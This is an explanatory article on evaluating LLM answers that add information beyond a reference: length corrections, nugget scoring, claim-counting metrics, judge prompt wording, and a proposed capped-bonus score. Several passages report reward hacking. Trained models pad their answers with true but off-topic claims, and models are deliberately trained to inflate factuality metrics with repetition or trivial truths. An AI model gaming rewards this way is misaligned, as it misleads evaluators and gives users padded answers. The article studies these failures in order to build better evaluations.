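Take two answers of ten words each to the question about emergencies in France:

- "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly."
- "112. In an emergency in France, the number is 112."

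The ambulance number is enrichment and the repetition is padding, but the two answers are the same length, so these corrections treat them alike. A word limit allows or rejects both, and a per-word penalty deducts the same amount from each. Both are compared with the same matched reference because they fall in the same word range, and the length term in a regression is identical for both. If the judge scored the two answers equally, they remain equal after any of these corrections, and if their scores differ, the difference comes from the judge.

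Correcting for length can do harm when the enriched answer is compared with a bare "112", even if the judge has no bias. Suppose models A and B give equally good basic answers, but B adds a useful fact on half of the questions. The judge picks B's answer 90 per cent of the time when it has the extra fact and 50 per cent of the time otherwise, so B's raw win rate is 70 per cent.

A simple regression with one term for the model and one for length would give B no credit for its extra knowledge, even though the judge was rewarding facts, not length. When the answers are equally long, B wins half the time, so the regression treats the models as equally good and attributes B's overall advantage to length. Setting the length difference to zero then gives an adjusted win rate of 50 per cent.

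In a second case, every useful fact is replaced with a repetition of the same length, and the judge with one that wrongly prefers the repetitive response 90 per cent of the time. The lengths and verdicts are the same as before, so the adjusted win rate is again 50 per cent, which is now correct. No improvement to the formula could distinguish the two cases, because the data it uses are identical. AlpacaEval's version reduces the problem slightly by limiting how much it can attribute to length, but that limit would also leave the repetitive responses with some undeserved credit.

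### Is length a confounder?

Statisticians correct for confounders, factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. If one model mostly received essay questions and another mostly arithmetic, the type of question could affect both the length and the scores of the answers. Correcting for the type of question would make the comparison fairer.

Length is different because it is partly a result of a model's quality. A better model can include more useful facts, which takes more words. Correcting for length is then like testing whether a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes while holding blood pressure constant. The drug may look useless because the analysis has removed the effect through which it prevents strokes.

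Longer answers can score higher for two reasons. A model may be wordy and the judge may favour length, or a model may know more and include more facts, which make the answer both better and longer. An evaluator wants to remove the first effect and keep the second, but a regression that controls only for word count reduces both. Replacing word count with Hu and colleagues' information mass wouldn't solve this, because information mass doesn't measure usefulness either.

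Dubois and colleagues, who developed one of these methods, call length an undesirable "mediator", meaning a step between cause and effect, and aim to estimate the effect that remains when that step is blocked. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who developed another, call length a confounder, but write that the definition of a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. They also warn that length may be correlated with real quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question shows its working.

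The disagreement is about whether length's effect on scores is undesirable. Much of it probably is when the prompt is neutral and the judge rewards filler. But if the prompt tells the judge to give extra credit for correct information beyond the reference answer, correcting for length partly cancels the credit the evaluator asked for.

### How models can exploit a correction

A developer who knows how scores are corrected for length can work around the correction. With a penalty per character, the easiest way is to delete whatever adds fewer points than the penalty takes away, which might be padding but might also be a caveat that the rubric omits. OpenAI leaves the details of its penalty out of the models' prompts, so a model can't read them during the test, but a developer could still train a model to write answers of the length that scores highest.

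Statistical corrections for length can overrate a model that cuts most of its answers short. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut most of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed those losses to length and so predicted that the model would do very well at equal length. The adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced this to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw rate.

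They compared their method with two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other calculates separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's and averages the two.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise and detailed prompts | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
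| Regression with limited length effect | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression did best on the first two measures, but division was harder to exploit and needs no fitted model. Averaging the two groups failed badly because one group can consist of just a few unusually good answers and still count for half the score.

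Arena's correction is probably harder to exploit by shortening answers. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Arena estimates a single effect from the votes on all models, so one developer has less influence over the estimate. A developer could still try to raise a model's score through features that the regression doesn't measure, such as tone.

### When a correction is the right choice

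Correcting for length is most defensible when extra words can't add anything the asker wants. If every answer should contain the same single fact and the prompt doesn't reward additions, a preference for the longer answer is almost certainly a mistake. A correction is also defensible when a judge has failed a padding test and the evaluator can't replace it.

A length-corrected score is also useful for checking a change to one model. If new training or a new prompt raises the raw score but not the score at equal length, the model may only have become wordier. The evaluator should then read some of the longer answers before judging the change, because they may contain facts that justify the higher score.

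A length penalty can also be justified on the separate ground that reading takes time, even when everything in a long answer is true and relevant. The penalty then reflects how much the evaluator values a reader's time, rather than correcting for the judge's errors. A sensible way to set the rate would be to ask readers how much extra length they would accept for another useful fact. A hurried patient and a specialist would probably give different answers.

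When a judge is instructed to give extra credit, the length-corrected score is more useful as a warning than as a replacement for the raw score. An evaluator can publish both scores alongside the average length, as OpenAI does for HealthBench. If the two scores rank the models differently, someone needs to read the answers from the models whose ranks changed most and check whether the extra words added useful information.

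## Can facts be counted so that padding earns nothing?

A length correction can't distinguish the ambulance number from a repetition of "112", because both add the same length. Counting facts might distinguish them, since the repetition adds no new fact. The evaluator then has to decide what one fact is, which facts deserve credit, and what to do about the rest of the answer. Human assessors faced these decisions twenty years before language models took over the grading.

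### Vital facts, okay facts and an allowance for length

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a series of evaluations called TREC. From 2003 to 2005, these included questions that called for a short profile, such as "Who is Aaron Copland?" For each question, an assessor read every system's answer and listed the facts, or nuggets, that belonged in a good one. A nugget had to be specific enough for the assessor to decide whether an answer contained it. The assessor labelled each nugget vital if a good answer had to include it, and okay if it was worthwhile but not essential.

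*Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reproduces the list of nuggets for AARP, an American organisation for older people. One vital nugget is that people can join from the age of 50, and one okay nugget is that volunteers do most of the work.

Recall is then the share of the vital nuggets that an answer contains. Precision is harder to measure because an assessor would have to count every fact in the answer, good or bad. Voorhees reports in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* that assessors found this unworkable. For example, it isn't obvious how many facts are in the statement that an actor "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of *Rear Window*. Scoring recall alone, however, would give full marks to a system that returned its entire document collection.

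TREC therefore used length as a stand-in for precision. Each nugget in the answer, vital or okay, added 100 characters to the answer's length allowance, not counting spaces. Precision was 1 if the answer fitted within its allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the length. The final score, F, was the same weighted average of precision and recall that the FORK training reward uses. NIST set *β* to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in the next two years, so recall counted for much more than precision.

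Suppose a list has five vital nuggets and an answer contains three of them, so recall is 0.6. The table shows three versions of that answer with *β* = 3.

| Answer | Characters | Allowance | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vital nuggets and one okay nugget | 350 | 400 | 1 | 0.625 |
| The same, plus 1,200 characters of padding | 1,550 | 400 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| The same as the first, plus two more okay nuggets | 550 | 600 | 1 | 0.625 |

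Padding lowers the score, while the two extra okay facts leave it unchanged. Voorhees intended that including an okay nugget would neither help nor hurt a TREC system's score.

The penalty for padding is mild, though. Suppose a system adds 1,200 characters to try to hit a fourth vital nugget. F rises to 0.70 if it succeeds and falls to 0.53 if it fails. With *β* = 3, the addition raises the expected F if the chance of success is above 57 per cent. With *β* = 5, the threshold is about 21 per cent.

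A true fact that isn't on the list counts as padding, because it adds characters without increasing the length allowance. This was less unfair to the systems at TREC, because the assessor wrote the list after reading all their answers and could add a good fact that only one of them had found. If someone later tests another system against the same list, any good fact that is new to the list still counts as padding.

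### How well the length allowance worked

Voorhees tried the method on eight sets of answers to 25 questions before TREC adopted it. The assessors marked each answer for content and organisation, based on their general impression, before making the nugget lists. The same two systems came top and the same two came bottom under both kinds of scoring. Voorhees concluded that length is a crude approximation to precision, but good enough to match people's sense of quality.

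The comparison covered only eight systems, and their order depended on *β*. With *β* = 5, the two best systems wrote about 940 and 1,120 characters per answer. With lower values, a system averaging 165 characters moved from fourth place to first, and the wordiest system, at about 1,240, fell from sixth to last. The evaluator has to choose whether *β* favours completeness or brevity, and Voorhees calls the value of 5 arbitrary.

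The vital and okay labels caused more trouble than the length allowance. An answer with no vital nuggets scored zero, however many okay ones it contained. For the F-16, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974, so a good profile without that date scored zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

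They asked nine more people to label the nuggets and combined all ten sets of labels into a "nugget pyramid". A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest number any nugget received for that question. Recall becomes the total weight of the nuggets found divided by the total weight of all the nuggets on the list. The length allowance is unchanged.

If everyone in the example above calls the five vital nuggets vital, and two people in ten say the same of each of the three okay nuggets, the total weight is 5.6. The answer with one okay nugget then scores 0.60 and the answer with three scores 0.67, so the additional okay nuggets now raise the score. This extra credit is limited because it goes only to facts on the list, and its size depends on how many people think a fact essential. This weighting also reduced the number of questions with a median of zero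 to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years.

Even a carefully made list can count the same fact twice. The official list for AARP has two okay nuggets that differ by a single word, one saying that AARP receives millions "for" product endorsements and the other that it receives millions "from" them. An answer that mentions this once could earn 200 characters of allowance by matching both.

### Automated nuggets without the allowance

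*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) automated the method for systems that write answers from documents they find. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents, drafts up to 30 nuggets, labels them vital or okay and keeps the 20 most important. It then marks whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

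This score measures only recall, with no precision term and no length allowance. Length is limited only by a 400-word cap. Below the cap, padding isn't penalised, and unlisted facts have no effect, whether they are true or invented. Okay nuggets don't affect the main score either, although a secondary score gives them half the weight of vital ones. Systems that wrote longer answers generally scored higher, but scores varied widely among answers of the same length. Pradeep and colleagues suggest looking at the best score that any system achieves at a given length.

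One of their examples shows how much the score depends on the list of nuggets. GPT-4o was asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, and its answer ends with a summary that repeats its opening sentences. The answer fully supports four of the nine vital nuggets on the automatic list, but only one of the six on a list that a NIST assessor had edited. It also contains four of the twelve okay nuggets on the edited list, including one that was vital on the automatic list, that the rulers received firearms for slaves. If okay nuggets count for half, these four raise the score on the edited list from 0.17 to 0.25. Otherwise it stays at 0.17. The repetition doesn't change any of these scores.

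In a larger comparison, *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) found that automatic scores ranked whole systems much as people did. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.89 when assessors edited draft lists and 0.73 when they wrote lists from scratch. On single questions it was far lower, averaging 0.49 with the edited lists, but keeping those lists and automating only the matching raised it to 0.66. Assessors took about an hour per question to edit a draft list and about two and a half hours to write one, so a sensible compromise is to have people check the lists and a model do the matching.

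### Counting the claims in the answer

Other metrics do without a list. They start from the answer, split it into claims and check each claim against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version and tested it on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. The score is

precision = supported claims / all claims.

Language models make it possible to count every claim, which TREC's assessors couldn't do. But Min and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their metric, FActScore. It doesn't measure recall, so a response of one correct sentence can score 100 per cent, and it weights every claim equally.

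The original human annotators could also label a claim irrelevant. The published figures suggest that an irrelevant claim lowered the score as much as an unsupported one, because ChatGPT's 58.3 per cent is its supported claims as a share of all its claims, including irrelevant ones. The automated version, which replaced annotators whose work cost $4 per biography, checks only whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is relevant.

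Min and colleagues also found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones for all three systems they studied. This is a good reason to check every claim in an answer that goes beyond the reference, because the additions usually come at the end.

### Credit that stops at K

The obvious repair is to add recall back in, but without a list nobody knows how many facts a complete answer should have. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues proposed choosing a number, K. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains K as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. If an answer makes *T* claims and the source supports *S* of them, then

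precision = *S* / *T*

recall at K = *S* / K, or 1 if *S* is greater than K.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, and is 0 if no claim is supported. The table shows F1@K for the emergency question with K = 4, assuming each number or statement counts as one claim.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "112" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 112, plus the numbers for ambulance, police and fire | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
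| The same four, plus the text number 114 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 112, plus three true facts about French geography | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 112, plus ambulance, police and fire, plus "the call costs two euros" | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

F1@K scores the enriched answer above the bare one, which plain precision can't do, and it penalises the false claim. It also limits how much a model can gain by writing more. But it gives the geography lesson full marks, because up to K claims, a true but irrelevant claim raises the score as much as the ambulance number does. Beyond K, neither raises the score if the rest of the answer is correct.

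The formula also encourages guessing. While *S* is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + K), and adding one claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current score. For the bare "112", that threshold is 20 per cent. The score can't exceed 1, so the threshold is never above 50 per cent, and a model whose *S* is below K can gain from adding claims that are more likely false than true.

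Padding can also raise the score after an answer has reached K true claims. Suppose K is 4 and an answer makes four true claims and four false ones. Its F1@K is 0.67. Four more true claims, however trivial, can't raise recall, but they raise the score to 0.80 by increasing precision.

Evaluators usually set K without asking users what it should be. *VERISCORE* (2024), a metric that checks claims against web search results, sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of the models under test. If most of those models start padding their answers, K rises, and a concise model's score falls even though its answers haven't changed.

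Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, show how large this effect can be. They scored the same Llama 3.1 8B biographies using values of K from five groups of models. F1@K was 0.44 when K was 5, from a group that included several models that answered in a few words, and 0.33 when K was 29, from a single model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses F1@K as its primary metric, with GPT-5 as the checker.

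### Filtering out trivial and repeated claims

Easy claims can inflate any metric that counts supported claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is a human has perfect precision. They then trained two small models to exploit this, using two sets of training examples. One set taught writing uninformative truths, and the other taught repeating easy facts and listing the alternatives when unsure.

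Their filter, Core, works between the splitting and the checking.

1. It removes claims that the original sentence doesn't support, apart from a small permitted share, since the splitting step sometimes invents them.
2. It compares the remaining claims in pairs. If one entails the other, it can keep only one of them.
3. It gives each claim a weight for how surprising it is, given statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous".
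4. It keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight, and the metric calculates precision on that set alone.

The weight of a claim *c* is the smallest value of −log P(*c* | *h*) over the trivial statements *h*. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95 per cent likely given "this person exists" has a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1 per cent likely has a weight of 4.6. Core drops any claim that a trivial statement already entails.

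The weights also handle hedged guesses. Suppose an answer states that a coin lands heads and tails, and the splitting step turns this into three claims: heads, tails, and both. Core keeps only the last, which is false, so the answer scores 0 instead of 50 per cent.

| Who wrote the biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normally | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to be uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
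| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained to be uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |

GPT-2, a 2019 model with little factual knowledge, scored 28 points higher than a normal Mistral on the ordinary metric. Core removed that advantage and barely changed the score of the honest biographies. In a second test, the researchers altered about half of the correct facts in some biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on the ordinary metric, but never with Core.

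In Core, repeating a fact neither raises nor lowers the score. Core reduces "112. In France, the number to call in an emergency is 112" to one claim and gives it the same score as "112". An evaluator who wants padding to lose marks needs a separate penalty for length.

A claim can also be surprising without being useful. Core would keep "France borders Spain", for example, because it doesn't follow from any trivial statement about emergency calls or repeat another claim. Jiang and colleagues mention an optional relevance check that gives no weight to claims from irrelevant sentences, but it relies on a language model's judgement, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

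### Training on a count

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write accurate long answers, using *VERISCORE* to count the claims. Early in the work, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This answer counted as detailed and accurate under the claim count.

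Their final reward has three terms:

reward = *S* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μ* × (1 if the answer beats a reference model's answer, otherwise 0).

The first term is for precision and the second is for detail. The third, called relevance, comes from a language model that compares the answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

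They trained models with different combinations of the terms and tested them on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
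| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Without the relevance term, the model with the best precision and the most facts per answer of the first three had the worst win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues looked at its answers and found that true but less pertinent general statements had inflated both measures. Verbosity bias can't easily explain the low win rate, since it would have helped these answers. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by a few points and raised the win rate above 50 per cent, but the problem returned when the researchers increased the weight on detail tenfold.

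The first term alone rewards extra claims because of the 1 in its denominator. "112" scores 1/2, and "112" with three true facts about French geography scores 4/5. The geography facts add 0.3, while the penalty for irrelevance is at most 0.1, because *μ* was 0.1 in the trained models. Filler adds less to a long answer; if 30 of its 40 claims are supported, ten more true claims raise the first term by only about 0.05. Filler therefore raises the score most when a model has little information about the subject, as with Leon Wildes.

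Amatya and colleagues retrained the method and saw the same kind of answer. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the first term. They had left out the relevance term in that run, but adding it in a second run made no measurable difference. They conclude that a model can exploit the reward with true but off-topic statements.

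That is a fair description of the incentive, but their experiment doesn't show that training made the problem worse. They ran only about a tenth of the original number of training steps, and the Llama model already padded its answers before training. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 7 points for the original model and 4 for the trained one. On more varied questions, it lowered precision by 13 and 15 points respectively. These results also don't contradict the much larger gains that Chen and colleagues reported, since the training was so much shorter.

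### Adding importance to the count

Amatya and colleagues found that *VERISCORE* counts repetitions as well as irrelevant claims. In a biography of the activist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims. Two runs of the metric on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, so the number of facts it counts in an answer isn't stable.

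They recommend removing irrelevant claims before scoring, but this step introduces errors. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Among the claims on which both agreed, 99 per cent of those the language model kept were relevant, but only 55 per cent of those it removed were irrelevant. A strict filter of this kind would remove many good additions along with the padding.

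Newer metrics give facts different weights. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses the automated nugget method, with its vital and okay labels, to identify the facts that matter most for a question. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures precision and recall against facts taken from source documents, and weights those facts by relevance and salience. It would presumably give the ambulance number more weight than the French border, which F1@K can't do.

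Another approach is to list what an answer should leave out. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) adds "avoid" nuggets for wrong or off-topic information, and an answer loses marks for including them. This works for foreseeable faults, such as the claim that 911 works everywhere, but it can't cover padding in general because there are too many irrelevant facts to list. FORK avoids this problem by treating every sentence as unnecessary unless it helps to meet a criterion, but it also penalises useful facts that the rubric omits.

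Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, look for the facts that separate good answers from mediocre ones. A language model compares pairs of answers, picks a winner, and writes a question that the winner answers much better than the loser. It repeats this to build a set of up to 20 questions, reusing earlier ones where it can. On three TREC tasks from 2025, no single way of writing the questions was always best. Questions the model wrote without seeing any answers did surprisingly well on most of the tasks.

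The approach suits extra credit because a fact that only the best answer contains can get onto the list. But if the model that picks the winners favours long answers, the questions will cover whatever those answers included, and the list will reward length too. Dietz and colleagues don't report a test for this.

### Which true facts did the asker need?

All these methods depend on a decision about how important each fact is. TREC's assessors labelled each nugget vital or okay, F1@K treats all facts as equal, and Core uses a measure of surprise. Checking claims more accurately wouldn't help decide which facts are important, since every fact in the geography lesson is true.

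People don't agree on which facts are important either. Lin and Demner-Fushman ranked the TREC systems nine times, using a different assessor's labels each time. The rankings resembled the official one (average correlations of 0.88 to 0.92) but never matched it. They argue that no assessor was more correct than the others. Language models seem to label facts as essential more readily than people do. On one set of 20 questions in the 2025 study by Pradeep and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled 70 per cent of its nuggets vital, compared with 59 per cent for the NIST assessors, who wrote their own lists.

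Some of this disagreement arises because the question often doesn't reveal the asker's situation. A traveller who can't speak needs the text number 114 more than any other number, but most people who ask for the emergency number will never use 114. A nugget pyramid would give 114 a low weight because few assessors would call it vital. That weight is reasonable as an average over everyone who might ask, but it gives the wrong score to an answer written for that traveller.

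## How should the judge's instructions be written and tested?

No list of facts covers everything a good answer might add, so some evaluators will still want to let the judge decide which additions to reward. They then have to define a good addition in the prompt and test how the judge applies that definition.

### Vague and specific wordings

A vague extra-credit instruction might be "Give a higher score if the answer adds correct information that the reference lacks." A judge following it exactly could reward "112. France borders Spain." for its irrelevant second sentence. The instruction that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used was better because it required the extra depth to be correct and relevant. But it didn't cover repetition or the size of the reward, and a judge could count every film version of *Miracle on 34th Street* as relevant.

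Liu and Wang wrote much more careful rules for ReVeR, their judge with a Python interpreter. ReVeR marks an answer pass or fail on each hard rule and from 0 to 100 on each principle. Added content can raise a principle's score only if it is "correct, relevant, non-redundant, appropriately scoped" and materially helps the answer meet that principle. Liu and Wang also instruct the judge not to reward length or confident wording, and not to penalise an adequate short answer.

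| Sentence added to "112" | Vague instruction | ReVeR's rules |
|---|---|---|
| "In France, the number to call in an emergency is 112." | No credit, unless the judge mistakes it for new information | No credit |
| "France borders Spain." | Credit | No credit |
| "Operators in Lyon answer within six seconds on average." | Credit if the judge believes it | Lower score if the claim matters and the judge is unsure |
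| "For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." | Credit | Credit if it helps to meet a principle |

ReVeR's rule deducts marks for claims like the one about Lyon instead of leaving the score unchanged, so a model can lose marks for adding correct information that its judge can't verify.

The last row depends on the rubric, which ReVeR writes before it is given any answer. A broad principle, such as giving callers the numbers they are likely to need, would also let the judge credit the advice about texting 114, but a narrow one would not.

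Liu and Wang report no run without these rules, so they haven't tested whether the rules work. The nearest evidence comes from models they trained on different judges' scores and then tested on Arena-Hard, a set of chat questions. Training on ReVeR's scores raised the Arena-Hard result by 3.1 points, or by 1.5 after a correction for length and formatting. Training on scores from Rubric-RM, an earlier judge, also raised it by 3.1 points, but by only 0.9 after the correction. The judges also differ in size, training and method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

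There is also some evidence that a judge's graded marks for quality are unreliable. When two answers met the same number of hard rules, their ranking depended on the principles, which favoured the better answer in only 58 to 59 per cent of cases. Credit for added content is part of those marks, which is a good reason to keep it small.

A careful prompt also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. ReVeR's rubric writer is instructed to avoid generic criteria. But after Liu and Wang trained it further to pick out the answers people preferred, the share of its criteria for chat questions that matched an expert's fell from 37.5 to 29.3 per cent. Its criteria were more often about general qualities such as accuracy and organisation.

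### Asking separate questions

An evaluator can learn more by asking the judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Phatthiyaphaibun, Nonesung and colleagues (2024) did this in *WangchanLion and WangchanX MRC Eval* for Thai-language models that answered questions about a passage. Five people assessed 100 answers from each of three models, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows how many answers received a "yes".

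| Question | SeaLLM V2 | WangchanLion | OpenThaiGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct, going by the reference? | 80 | 67 | 60 |
| Does it add relevant information from the passage? | 80 | 19 | 38 |
| Does it add irrelevant information from the passage? | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Does it add information that is not in the passage? | 45 | 5 | 32 |
| *Average length in words* | 27.8 | 5.5 | 10.4 |

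SeaLLM scored lowest on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference, with 16 out of 100 against 46 for WangchanLion, because its extra words lowered the overlap. The separate verdicts showed that SeaLLM was correct most often and usually added something useful. They also showed that almost half of its answers went beyond the passage, which a score for correctness alone would not have shown.

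How serious that is depends on the use. If an evaluator adds the first two counts and subtracts the next two, SeaLLM gets 95 and WangchanLion 58. If the penalty for information from outside the passage is doubled, SeaLLM gets 50 and WangchanLion 53. Any single score depends on a choice of weights like this one, and a reader who sees only the total can't change the weights.

Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues treat information from outside the passage as a fault even when it is true. An evaluator who wants to reward such information should instead treat a "yes" to the fourth question as a signal to check the claim. The verdicts also don't record quantity, so an answer with one irrelevant fact gets the same "yes" as an answer with ten.

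The researchers then put the same four questions to GPT-4. Their published figures imply the following counts for all 300 answers.

| Verdict | People said yes | GPT-4 said yes | Both said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 207 | 197 | 195 |
| Relevant addition | 137 | 70 | 66 |
| Irrelevant addition | 73 | 87 | 48 |
| Not in the passage | 82 | 61 | 46 |

GPT-4 agreed closely with people on correctness but missed more than half of the relevant additions, and people disagreed with almost half of its "irrelevant" verdicts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and current judges may do much better. But an evaluator who checked only the first row would have concluded that this judge was excellent, even though extra credit depends on the other three rows.

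Asking each question in a separate call is probably safer. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. For instance, when Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only a rule on regulated advice, it found that an answer recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke the rule. When it checked the same answer against all of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains the rule, it found no violation. Every model tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew. Prompts for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but clearer rules did.

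A program should also calculate the total from the judge's separate marks, because the judge's overall verdict may not follow from them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that many widely used judges don't faithfully apply the scoring scheme they are given.

### A proposal: core score first, then a capped bonus

The scheme below combines these ideas. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

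1. The judge compares the answer with the reference and ignores all additions. A complete, correct answer gets 8 points, a partly correct one gets 4 and a wrong one gets 0.
2. In a second call, the judge lists the added claims and labels each as useful, unneeded, false or unconfirmed. It has a search engine or source documents, and must quote evidence before it labels a claim useful or false. Repetitions and irrelevant facts count as unneeded.
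3. A program calculates the total.

If *U*, *I* and *F* are the numbers of useful, unneeded and false additions, then

score = core + max(0, min(2, *U*) − *I*) − 2*F*.

The middle term is the bonus, which applies only when the core answer has the full 8 points. The total can't fall below 0.

| Answer | Core | Bonus | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "112" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 112, plus the ambulance number | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
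| 112, plus the ambulance, police and fire numbers | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 112, plus the ambulance number and the Spanish border | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 112, plus the claim about operators in Lyon | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 112, plus "the call costs two euros" | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| "112, 911 or 999" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap has the same purpose as K in F1@K, but each unneeded addition also takes a point off this bonus until it reaches zero. Below the cap, if the judge labels every claim correctly, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being true. At the cap, another claim can't raise the score, and any chance that it is false or irrelevant lowers the expected score.

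The cap also limits the damage from a lenient judge. If the judge wrongly accepts every addition, an answer gains at most 2 points, and a partly correct answer still can't overtake a fully correct one. ReVeR's scoring has a similar safeguard, since all the graded principles together are worth slightly less than one hard rule.

The numbers 8 and 2 are arbitrary. As a training reward, the scheme would not discourage a model that had learned to pad, because padding a bare "112" doesn't lower the score. In the FORK experiment, general criteria that every part of an answer should be necessary barely shortened answers, so a developer should probably deduct points for each unneeded sentence instead.

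### A test with six versions of each answer

An evaluator can measure the effect of an extra-credit instruction, however it is worded, by writing answers with known faults and grading them twice, with and without the instruction. The judge, its settings and the rest of the prompt should stay the same. Each question needs six versions of the answer, and the five longer ones should be about the same length.

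All the scores in this table are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10. They represent averages over many questions, such as the one about the emergency number.

| Version | Example | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Effect relative to the bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare correct answer | "112." | 8.0 | 7.6 | – |
| Padding | "112. In an emergency in France, the number is 112." | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.6 |
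| True and useful | "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." | 8.3 | 9.1 | +1.2 |
| True but irrelevant | "112. To the south-west, France has a border with Spain." | 7.9 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Plausible but false | "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 16 directly." | 7.8 | 8.5 | +1.1 |
| Several alternatives | "The number is 112, or possibly 911, or else 999." | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.5 |

The last column shows how much the instruction changes each version's lead over the bare answer. The padded version leads by 0.1 points without the instruction and by 0.7 with it, so the instruction adds 0.6 points.

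With this instruction, the judge mostly rewards the presence of a plausible claim, since useful facts gain 1.2 points and false facts gain 1.1. Padding gains half as much as useful facts do, which suggests that part of the reward goes to any extra sentence. The bare answer loses 0.4 points although it is as correct as before, so the judge now treats the absence of extra information as a fault. Answers that list several alternatives still clearly fail.

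An evaluator with these results should reject the prompt. More specific wording might fix the rows for padding and irrelevant facts. To catch the false facts, the judge probably needs evidence or a search tool, since it can't apply "only if correct" to a claim it can't check. A good instruction would produce a clear gain for useful facts and a change close to or below zero in the other rows.

The false version needs the most care. In the example, it differs from the useful version by one digit, so the two have the same length, topic and confidence. Any difference in their scores must come from that digit. The false claim shouldn't contradict the reference, because a judge can catch a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. The facts should also be about as obscure as those in the answers the judge will grade.

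Useful and false versions test opposite errors, and a judge that rarely makes one can often make the other. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school pupils. They accepted more than 96 per cent of the correct feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the incorrect feedback. Soumik's expansion and truncation pairs, which test for padding and missing content, wouldn't reveal this problem because they contain no false additions.

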